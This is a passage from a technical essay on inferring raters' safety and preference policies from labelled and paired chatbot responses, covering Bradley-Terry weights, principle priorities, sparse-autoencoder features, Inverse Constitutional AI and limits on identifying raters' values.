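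The models predict the original BeaverTails labels much better than any model rater's labels. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the original labels may be more consistent, but the labels may also be easier to predict because they mostly record a topic. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes the category of drugs, weapons and banned substances largely as a list of subjects, including marijuana, laughing gas, bootlegging and ivory. Among the examples Oesterling and colleagues print, the original label is "safe" for a response that recommends where to buy a term paper, although BeaverTails lists plagiarism as a harm in another category, and "unsafe" for one that says what cartels pay drug mules. If "unsafe" here just means that a response belongs in the drugs and weapons category, a list of topics should predict it well. In that case, the 90% accuracy doesn't show that the method would work for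 a rater who cares about how a response treats its topic.

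## Recovering priorities from choices between two responses

A user tells a chatbot that he is tired and can't concentrate. One response tells him to see a doctor now, because he may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. Another tells him to see a doctor, who will surely make him feel better soon. A rater could mark both responses safe, and her labels would show only that both were safe enough for her. If she has to choose between them, her choice shows whether accuracy matters more to her than sparing the user anxiety. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use this example in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* to argue that choosing a response always means putting some principles ahead of others. A safe-or-unsafe label reveals such a priority only when the priority changes which label the rater gives.

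### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model of these choices, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a score and predicts the choice from the difference between the scores. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the model is:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Σ w_j (x_j^A − x_j^B))

Here x_j^A is the value of feature j in response A, and σ is the same function as in the logistic model for single labels. Suppose the rater gives a weight of 2 to "refers the user to a doctor", 1.5 to "reassures the user" and 1 to "names possible causes". The alarming response scores 3 and the reassuring one 3.5, so the probability that she chooses the alarming one is σ(3 − 3.5) ≈ 38%.

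Both responses mention a doctor, so the weight on that feature cancels out, and the chance would still be 38% if the weight were 0 or 20. We therefore can't learn the weight of a feature from choices if the two responses always share it. They always share the prompt, but the prompt can still change how much a feature of the response matters. A rater may welcome a refusal to explain bomb-making and dislike a refusal to share a pancake recipe, so the two kinds of refusal need separate features.

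The formula also has no bias term, because neither response is the default. If the researcher adds one, it measures the rater's tendency to pick the response shown first.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues use principles as their features, meaning criteria in ordinary language such as "refer to experts". For every pair and every principle, a scorer records +1 if response A fits the principle better, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither clearly does. Each pair then belongs to one of three groups:

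- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

They compare raters to judges, who have discretion when legal principles conflict or give no answer. A consensus leaves no room for discretion, so they call a choice against it arbitrary:

Arbitrariness = (consensus pairs where the rater chose the other response) / (consensus pairs where the rater made a choice)

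For conflicts, they measure how often one principle beats another, which they call its supremacy:

Supremacy of c over d = (pairs where the rater sided with c against d) / (pairs where c and d conflict and the rater made a choice)

Finally, they give each principle a priority, a number that works like a chess player's rating. The difference between two priorities predicts how often one principle beats the other, as σ(w_c − w_d). A computer finds the priorities that maximize this sum over all pairs of principles:

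Σ f_cd [S_cd ln σ(w_c − w_d) + (1 − S_cd) ln σ(w_d − w_c)]

S_cd is the supremacy of principle c over principle d, and f_cd is the share of response pairs in which the two conflict, so frequent conflicts get more weight. A principle that always wins or always loses has an infinite priority and is left out of the calculation.

In an invented example, a rater chooses between 200 pairs of responses, which the researcher scores on three principles. In 50 pairs no principle favours either response. Another 90 have a consensus, and she goes against it in 9, so her arbitrariness is 10%. In each of the remaining 60, two principles conflict and the third is indifferent:

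| Conflict | Pairs | First principle wins | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid harm" against "be helpful" | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| "Avoid harm" against "refer to experts" | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| "Refer to experts" against "be helpful" | 18 | 12 | 67% |

Priorities of 0 for "be helpful", 0.69 for "refer to experts" and 1.39 for "avoid harm" reproduce all three supremacies. Only the differences between priorities matter, so adding 5 to each would give the same supremacies.

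Real choices seldom fit this well. If "avoid harm" beat "be helpful", "be helpful" beat "refer to experts", and "refer to experts" beat "avoid harm", each 80% of the time, all three priorities could come out the same. The rater would appear to have no preferences, although she has three strong ones that form a cycle. A table of how often each one beat the others would show the cycle, so it is worth reading before relying on the priorities.

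### Priorities in two safety datasets

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset has a complete list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 from the Collective Constitutional AI project, ranging from "reject cruelty" to "be obedient". They had GPT-4o score each pair on one principle at a time, with the responses in both orders, and excluded the few cases in which the order affected the result.

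The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of the pairs of responses, and each principle did not distinguish the two responses in more than half of the pairs. This makes it hard to study a single rater, because 400 ordinary pairs of responses would yield only 60 to 80 conflicts to cover the 210 possible pairings of 21 principles. A shorter list of principles would help, as would choosing responses on which the principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues avoided the problem by treating each dataset's human raters as one annotator, so the priorities they found may not match those of any individual rater.

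On HH-RLHF, "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty" had the highest priorities, while "be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" were near the bottom. This ranking is plausible for choices about harmlessness, but the method can credit the wrong principle. When several principles favour the chosen response, each gets a win over every principle on the other side. In one conversation, the user says some people will always be rich and others poor. GPT-4o judged that five principles, including "value human equality" and "rectify systemic bias", favoured the response the rater chose, and only "avoid professional advice" favoured the other. One choice therefore produced five wins, though the rater may have cared about only one of those principles, or none.

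This can reverse a ranking. Suppose "avoid harm" and "refer to experts" both oppose "be helpful" in 100 pairs, and the rater sides with them in 90. In another 20 pairs, "refer to experts" opposes "be helpful" alone, and she sides with it only twice. The supremacy of "refer to experts" over "be helpful" is 92 out of 120, or 77%, so it gets the higher priority. Yet she nearly always prefers helpfulness when only those two conflict. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the principles' scores at once avoids this mistake. It gives "refer to experts" a weight 2.2 below that of "be helpful" and attributes the 90 wins in the first set of pairs to "avoid harm".

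Buyl and colleagues also compared rankings by the share of principle pairs that two raters put in opposite orders. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's ranking differed from the human one on 35% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3's on 53%. A random ranking would differ on about half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DeepSeek-V3's ranking differed from the human one on 16%, so a model's agreement with people on one dataset is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

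### Choices against a consensus

Human raters went against a consensus of the principles in more than a quarter of cases on HH-RLHF:

| Rater | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model trained on their choices | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

GPT-4o looks almost perfectly principled because it also scored the principles. As Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, its rate of 0.65% shows that its overall choices agree with its own scoring. The language models could also answer that neither response was better, and the measure ignores those pairs. This probably lowered the rates for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude as well, since they could decline to choose when the two responses were close.

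The human choices are "arbitrary" only relative to these 21 principles and GPT-4o's reading of them. Carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation for the HH-RLHF figure. A rater who flips a coin goes against the consensus half the time, so raters who otherwise always followed it would have to flip a coin for 58% of these pairs. A reward model trained on more than 40,000 choices should also average out most random slips, much as Goldberg's formulas did for clinicians, yet this one still went against the consensus in 21.8% of cases. Some of those cases are surely the model's mistakes, since it predicted only 75% of the human choices it was tested on. Still, the result suggests that many of the "arbitrary" choices follow a pattern that the model learned.

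A missing principle could explain the pattern. None of the 21 principles mentions clarity or length, for example, and a rater comparing two harmless responses may pick the clearer one. The consensus can also be weak, because a single principle is enough to create it if the responses tie on the other 20, and the scores don't record how much better a response fits that principle. GPT-4o's scores are sometimes odd, too. When a user asked whether people were still trying to convict Trump of inciting a riot, it judged that a response calling the question too broad did more to "reject conspiracy theories" than one saying that the Justice Department was suing him.

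A researcher who can still reach the raters should show them some of these pairs again. Raters will repeat a choice if they based it on a principle missing from the list, but usually not if it was a slip. If the raters can't be reached, the researcher can look for features that the "arbitrary" choices share, including features that aren't on the list.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

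Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find such features by looking at how paired responses differ. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and they subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the result and tries to rebuild it:

1. The encoder turns the 1,536 differences into 32 values.
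2. The network keeps the largest values, about four per pair on average, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds the original differences from the values that remain.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt version more accurate.

With so few values per pair, the network does best if each of the 32 represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response refusing and the other complying. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

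The network's features have no names, so GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. Given only this description, GPT-5-mini then marks which response fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if the marks correlate significantly with the network's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset had descriptions that passed this test. However, with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, even after correcting for 32 tests, and the average correlation was only 0.33. Many descriptions therefore match their features only loosely, and Movva and colleagues advise users to read examples before relying on a description.

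Up to this point the method hasn't used any of the raters' choices, so a developer can run it before paying for any labels. It has found what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between responses that the dataset could reveal a preference about. If neither response ever refuses, the choices can't show what raters think of refusals. In two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to hold conversations about values, but the responses differed in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with diverse values, which differed more in content.

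The choices come in at the last step, which finds expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response raters choose:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β z + γ ℓ)

Here z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ separates a preference for long responses from a preference for what they tend to contain. But the model includes only one feature at a time, so a feature's estimated effect can still include the effect of another feature that tends to occur with it.

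### Conflicting preferences about safety

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, votes on Reddit comments, the Tulu 3 training mixture, and LMArena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers. The complete lists of features, in Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, include several about safety:

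| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Explains how to commit or conceal wrongdoing | −30 | 19% |

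The change is the difference between a response's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when the competing response has it. A change of −31 points means that a refusal wins roughly 35% of the time and loses roughly 65%. LMArena voters and PKU raters thus have opposite preferences, and a developer who combines the two datasets trains a model on contradictory choices.

Movva and colleagues call the LMArena votes misaligned. The votes are poor evidence about safety, but they may be good evidence of what the voters wanted, which was often the content they had just asked for.

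The features don't show why raters chose as they did. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the users' requests. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping to help the environment. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

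### How much the features explain

Across five datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. They achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, one of the main safety datasets.

Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the roughly four features on which the responses differed, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen features on which they did not. This is limited support for the raters' stated reasons, because the network identified those features without using the choices, and an explanation counted as a match even if it praised something the feature described as absent. The result shows that raters mention real differences between responses,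 but they could do this without knowing which difference decided their choice.

Changing the labels is a stronger test of whether a feature matters for training. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and reversed the votes, so that the refusals won. A reward model trained on the original votes had 8.9% accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where random guessing gets 25%. Training with the reversed votes raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks. Reversing the same votes also changed the LMArena ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points. However, the new labels reflect the researchers' view of safety, so they can't be used to infer the voters' policy.

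The same approach can estimate an individual rater's weights from few choices. In Community Alignment, raters disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between raters, and an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Each rater's weight started at the group average and was adjusted using up to 16 of that rater's conversations. This raised the AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points, a small gain, but from adjusting only one feature. When only a few conversations were used, it helped to pick those in which the responses differed most in format.

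### Model raters' choices

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used the same kind of autoencoder to study three model raters, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models chose between responses in 27,734 pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. The effect on win rate of fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request instead of refusing it was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. Since the people included LMArena voters, the difference may mean that the models followed a safety policy more closely.

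On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than the site's users. Its preference for clarifying facts or formal procedures over suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology was about 16 points stronger. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes on only about 30% of the legal and academic pairs, while random guessing would agree on about half. Either it systematically preferred the less popular comments, or the human labels were reversed. Surprisingly, Reddit users also appeared to favour automated replies that pointed to outside resources. Anyone using the legal findings should first check whether the labels are correct.

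The readable features predicted the models' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. A neural network trained directly on the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84. Wedgwood and colleagues could find reliable descriptions for at most 6 of 32 features extracted from the network, compared with 18 from the autoencoder. They attribute the network's higher AUC to nonlinear relationships between responses and choices. But the network also received the prompt, while the autoencoder was given only the difference between the responses, so part of the gap may come from refusals and other features whose value depends on what the user asked.

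### Features fixed in advance or discovered

Principles fixed in advance are easier to compare between raters and can come straight from the written policy. If raters put "be helpful" above "avoid harm" too often, a policy writer knows which instruction to clarify. But a fixed list can't reveal an influence that nobody thought to include. LMArena voters, for example, favoured responses with headings, lists and bold text by 19 points, and no safety policy would list such formatting.

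Discovered features can reveal these habits, and when Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis on HH-RLHF with a different random seed, most features had a close match. Their descriptions are less dependable than a principle that someone wrote down, and linking them to the written policy takes extra work. (A language model can also propose principles by reading the choices, which produces a list closer in form to a policy.)

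A sensible procedure is to fit weights to the written policy's principles first, then add discovered features and keep those that improve predictions on new pairs. Pairs that differ only in one feature, such as formatting, can then test whether that feature changes the rater's choice. The fixed list of principles should include rare but severe harms even if the autoencoder never finds them. Its 32 features have to account for the most common differences between responses, so it is unlikely to have a separate feature for working nerve agent instructions that appear in one pair out of 10,000.

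## Putting the recovered policy into words

The logistic model fitted to GPT-4o's labels gives "weaponry" a weight of 1.328, which is of little use to the team that writes the safety policy. They need a sentence, such as "a response that describes a weapon is unsafe, even in a history lesson". If they think history lessons should be exempt, they can then amend the sentence.

Sentences also let people correct a researcher's model of their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people chose the more ethical of two actions in 20 moral dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it seemed to reveal, such as how much they valued privacy, and kept or removed each one. Adding these edits to the choice data made the model's predictions of held-out choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate.

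### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback on responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train another model on that feedback. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with choices between pairs of responses and looked for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them:

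1. Show a language model a pair of responses and the rater's choice, and ask for principles that would explain the choice. Do this for every pair.
2. Group similar principles into clusters with an embedding model.
3. Keep one principle from each cluster, chosen at random, to remove near-duplicates.
4. Ask a model which response each remaining principle favours in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant. Compare these votes with the rater's choices.
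5. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top few.
6. Give a model the final list and see how often it makes the same choices as the rater, preferably on new pairs.

The 10% threshold is a poor default for safety. If a principle against nerve agent instructions applied to 10 pairs out of 200 and matched the rater's choice every time, step 5 would still discard it.

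Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on invented data that followed known rules, such as "prefer cats over dogs", and often recovered principles close to those rules. They then used 648 pairs of chatbot answers from AlpacaEval, each of which four people had compared. GPT-4o reproduced the human choices about as well without a list of principles as with one, because it already shared most of the raters' preferences. To make the test harder, the researchers reversed all the human choices and derived new lists from 65 pairs. On new pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with a list and 27% without one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists, did no better than guessing.

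A high score in step 6 is therefore weak evidence for a list unless the same model scores lower without it. The model's proposals also need testing, since performance fell on every dataset when the researchers left out steps 4 and 5.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote lists for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Each list improved predictions of that user's choices but not of the other user's. However, the users had made only 9 and 12 choices, so the researchers tested each list on the same choices they had used to write it. A principle with random outputs has a 2% chance of matching at least eight of nine choices, and among 100 such principles, there is an 86% chance that at least one does. A list for one rater needs far more labels than this, including some held back for testing.

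### Why a list is not yet a rule

Suppose a user asks whether he can double his dose of sleeping pills. Response A says yes in one short sentence. Response B tells him at some length to ask a pharmacist first. The researcher has recovered three principles, in order of importance:

| Principle | Response it favours |
|---|---|
| Avoid advice that could injure the user | B |
| Answer the question directly | A |
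| Be brief | A |

Under a majority vote, A wins two to one. Under strict priority, the most important principle that applies decides, so B wins. With priority weights, either could win. If the weights are 2, 0.8 and 0.7, B wins by 2 to 1.5, but if the first weight is only 1, A wins. A policy team that approved the three sentences would therefore not know whether it had approved A or B.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) use the term "executor" for whatever turns the principles into a decision. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the executor is a language model that reads the principles and picks a response. Clifford and colleagues compared this model judge with four executors whose workings a person can inspect. They averaged the results over all 18 combinations of six language models and three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena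 and PRISM). These datasets record general preferences between chatbot answers, so the figures may differ for safety labels.

This table shows how often each executor matched the human choice on new pairs, and how often it agreed with the model judge. The original principles come from the 2024 method, and the refined ones from an improved version called ICAI+.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
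|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Strict priority | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs, and in each case exactly one of them matched the human choice. The judge was 3.8 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right and the majority vote wrong on about 15.2% of all pairs, and the reverse on about 11.4%. The judge was therefore right in only 57% of the disagreements.

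Part of the judge's small advantage may come from its own preferences. Its prompt asked which response was "better overall" based on the principles, and Clifford and colleagues point out that a judge can add criteria missing from the list or make up for vague wording. This makes its choices more accurate, but it also means the list explains them less fully.

Simpler executors, such as a majority vote among principles, also have problems. When the researchers chose up to 30 of the original principles to maximize the vote's accuracy on the training pairs, it reached 69.5% on those pairs but 60.7% on new ones. A majority vote also gives extra weight to repeated ideas. If a list contains "be helpful", "answer the question" and "give practical steps", helpfulness gets three votes and can outvote a single principle against harm.

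The strict-priority executor ranked principles by how accurately they predicted the training choices. For safety labels, this could rank a principle about formatting above one about injury if raters followed the formatting principle more reliably. A policy team that wants strict priority should therefore set the order itself, then check how well that order predicts the labels.

A decision tree checks one principle at a time, and the result determines which principle it checks next. Clifford and colleagues prove that, with 29 principles, a tree needs at least 2^14 (16,384) endpoints to represent a majority vote exactly, but only 59 to represent strict priority. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to resemble a priority list, even if the rater weighs many considerations together. With the refined principles, the single tree agreed with strict priority on 95.5% of pairs.

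### Refining the principles

Many of the original principles were too narrow to be useful, such as one that preferred the response with "more specific hashtags". In the run that used DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the typical selected principle applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs. The selected principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs they applied to and 59% on new pairs.

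ICAI+ tests each principle on up to 100 labelled pairs soon after a model proposes it. In most runs, it discards principles that apply to fewer than 2% to 4% of pairs, or that match the rater's choice less than 55% of the time. If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, a model uses examples where the principle succeeded and failed to rewrite it with clearer wording or exceptions. ICAI+ then tests the new version in the same way.

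A principle can be cut for low accuracy after only five votes, which is harsh. One that is right 65% of the time has a 24% chance of being wrong on at least three of its first five votes. Researchers should wait for more votes before discarding rare safety principles.

Refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 points but the model judge's by only one. The two were then almost equally accurate but still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs. A policy team can't tell from accuracy alone which of them is closer to how the raters combine principles.

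Some of the rewritten principles also contain a conflict within a single sentence. One is to prefer accurate, practical instructions "unless correctness of the instructions is itself the primary focus, then prioritize accuracy". The exception repeats the principle's requirement for accuracy. Other exceptions are more useful, as in preferring concrete details unless the user asked for brevity, but someone still has to decide when they apply.

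### Two models, one principle

The model that scores the principles also has to interpret them. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 120 principles, 60 original and 60 refined, to the same pairs. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. When one model applied the original principles twice, its two sets of judgments agreed 80.5% of the time, even at temperature zero.

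Agreement varied widely between models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one another on 78% to 80% of votes for the original principles, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, which the researchers describe as the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67%. The estimates for individual pairs are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from using small models to save money.

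The scoring prompt may also have added noise by instructing the models to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the response that "fits better overall". If two responses follow a principle equally well, this instruction can lead a model to vote on general preference instead of the principle. Letting the scorer record a tie would give a better measure of what the principle contributes.

### What to report

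Anyone who publishes a recovered list should also name the model that applied the principles, give its prompt, and state how the votes became a decision, including the order of the principles under strict priority or their weights in a weighted sum. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) does part of this by combining the verdicts on separate criteria in an explicit formula, whose sign determines which response wins.

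It also helps to run two executors on the same pairs and read the cases where they disagree. In the sleeping-pill example, the policy team would see from the disagreement that it needs to add a sentence such as "the risk of injury outweighs directness and brevity". The team can then ask raters whether they apply that priority, and check their answers against the labels.

### Principles that only sound right

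A model that proposes a reason for a rater's choice is in much the same position as the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. It can suggest a plausible cause, but it has no access to the actual one. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles correlate with raters' choices and may not have caused them, and their software displays a warning to this effect whenever it produces a list of principles.

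For example, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses applied to 97% of pairs in Chatbot Arena and matched 57% of the choices. The principle would match raters' choices whether they like length itself or the extra information that long responses contain.

Very different lists can also be about equally accurate. Clifford and colleagues derived one list from PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and another with GPT-4o-mini. The first included showing "understanding of the user's concern" and staying true to a character, and the second included advice on cash flow and not mentioning "previous recipe failures". Each model then judged new pairs using its own list, with accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0% respectively. Principles about recipes and cash flow can't apply to many conversations, so the judges' own preferences may account for much of this accuracy. Running each judge without its list would show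 how much.

People's approval of a description doesn't show that it is accurate. When Wojtowicz and colleagues repeated their experiment with choices between films, removing statements that participants rejected did not improve predictions (the estimated effect was −0.7 points). Participants still clearly preferred the summaries based on their edits. A rater might similarly approve a flattering description of her safety policy that predicts her labels no better than the one she rejected.

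### Describing one rater's values

A list of principles can also describe one rater instead of a whole dataset. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's ratings and asked it to list values or beliefs the person might hold. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, then used this value profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. The raters don't need to have labelled the same items.

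One of their datasets was the larger version of DICES, with 990 conversations and 160 raters. Without any information about the rater, the second model predicted 71.8% of the safety ratings correctly. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro raised this to 75.7%, and up to 16 of the rater's own labels raised it to 77.0%. Demographic information did not help. Profiles written by two smaller models did not help either, so a researcher should check that a profile improves predictions before showing it to anyone.

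Sorensen and colleagues also compared the methods by cross-entropy loss, which takes the predicted probabilities into account. The loss was 0.668 without information about the rater, 0.594 with Gemini's profile and 0.563 with the 16 labels. The profile therefore gave about 70% (0.074/0.105) of the improvement that the labels gave. This comparison favours the profiles because, going by the paper's description of its set-up and the size of the dataset, Gemini received about 200 labels per DICES rater on average, while the second model received at most 16.

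The profiles are easy to read but can be hard to apply. One profile that fitted many DICES raters listed both "Sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional" and "Prioritizes intention over impact". If a chatbot gives dangerous advice while trying to help, the first phrase points to "unsafe" and the second to "safe". The second model has to resolve these conflicts using what it learned from other people's ratings, so a profile has the same executor problem as a list of principles.

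The prompt for writing profiles also included the words "okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Another DICES profile includes "Focus on last turn in the conversation". An auditor can test this by changing an earlier turn, which makes it more useful than a guess about someone's values.

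Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their own profiles. This would give raters some control over how a developer describes them, and they might correct mistakes that no outsider could detect. But a rater may also delete an accurate line because it embarrasses her, so the researcher should keep both versions and compare how well they predict labels she hasn't given yet.

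## Testing whether the recovered rule is the rater's own

A recovered rule can sound plausible and predict a rater's labels without being the rule she follows, because many rules fit the same labels. Having her label better-chosen items can rule out some of the alternatives. But even her labels for every possible item would not be enough to determine what she values, because they also depend on what she knows and notices.

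### Values and mistakes

Suppose a rater marks a response safe even though it recommends cleaning a bath with bleach and ammonia. She may not know that the mixture gives off toxic gas, or she may know and think that users should look after themselves. Both explanations predict the same label for this response and every other one like it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split an agent into a reward function R, which records how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent's policy π is then p(R). Even perfect knowledge of π doesn't rule out any R, because the planner could be one that ignores R and always produces π.

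Such a planner is absurd, so it is natural to look for the simplest explanation instead. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. Applied to a rater, three of the simplest explanations are:

| What she values | How she chooses | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She always follows π | She labels without caring about anything |
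| Each label that π gives | She picks the label she values most | She wants to give exactly the labels she gives |
| Every label except those that π gives | She picks the label she values least | She dislikes all her own labels |

Any correct explanation has to generate π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. These three explanations need only that program and a few extra lines. Reversing the signs of both p and R also leaves the labels unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation that a rater wants to protect users and usually succeeds is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the rater wants to hurt them and usually fails.

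Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't distinguish the protective rater from the hostile one.

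A developer who only wants to predict or copy the labels doesn't need to know whether the recovered rule is the rater's own. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about imitation learning, which can work well even if the inferred preferences are wrong. The question matters to a developer who has to decide whether to teach the rater some chemistry or talk to her about acceptable risk.

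### Telling a missed harm from a tolerated one

People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, and call these normative assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers one such assumption, that people are close to optimal at getting what they want. If this held for raters, they would usually notice harm and label it as they intend.

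The assumption rules out the hostile rater who keeps failing, but it doesn't help with the bleach example, since a competent rater can still lack one fact. It can also mislead if taken too far. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A method that treated everything the student did as intended would infer that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that no model of how preferences lead to behaviour will be completely correct, except perhaps in narrow domains.

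Shah and colleagues' alternative is to watch people do some tasks where their goal is already known, learn how they err, and use this to interpret their other behaviour. A researcher could place 20 responses that contain a toxic mixture among others that don't, and offer the rater a bonus for each one she spots. Her goal is then clear, so her misses reflect what she knows or notices. Suppose she has marked similar responses safe in her ordinary work. If she finds 19 of the 20, she probably doesn't mind them, but if she finds only four, she has probably been missing them.

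This inference assumes that she is as alert in her ordinary work as when someone pays her to look for poison. Shah and colleagues similarly need to assume that people plan the same way in similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption. They got mixed results with simulated agents that had built-in biases in a small navigation game. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them introduced errors that outweighed the gain. A 20-item quiz needs no neural network, so for raters the assumption about alertness is the bigger worry.

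The researcher can also add a note telling the rater that the mixture gives off toxic gas, then ask her to label the response again. If she still marks it safe, ignorance of the gas was not the reason for her first label. If she changes her label, she may have learned something from the note or only guessed that the researcher wanted a different answer. The researcher can measure how often a note alone leads her to switch to "unsafe" by adding true but irrelevant facts to other responses.

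Evidence other than labels can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but if she were a computer program, reading the code could show which is right. A researcher can inspect a model rater this way, but only after working out what its internal quantities represent.

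With people, the closest equivalents are their own accounts and traces of what they read. Raters' accounts are sometimes wrong, but they can supply information that labels can't, such as "I didn't know that was poisonous." Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values and rationality change with things like the order of the questions, so these accounts need checking against the quiz.

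### Predicting new labels

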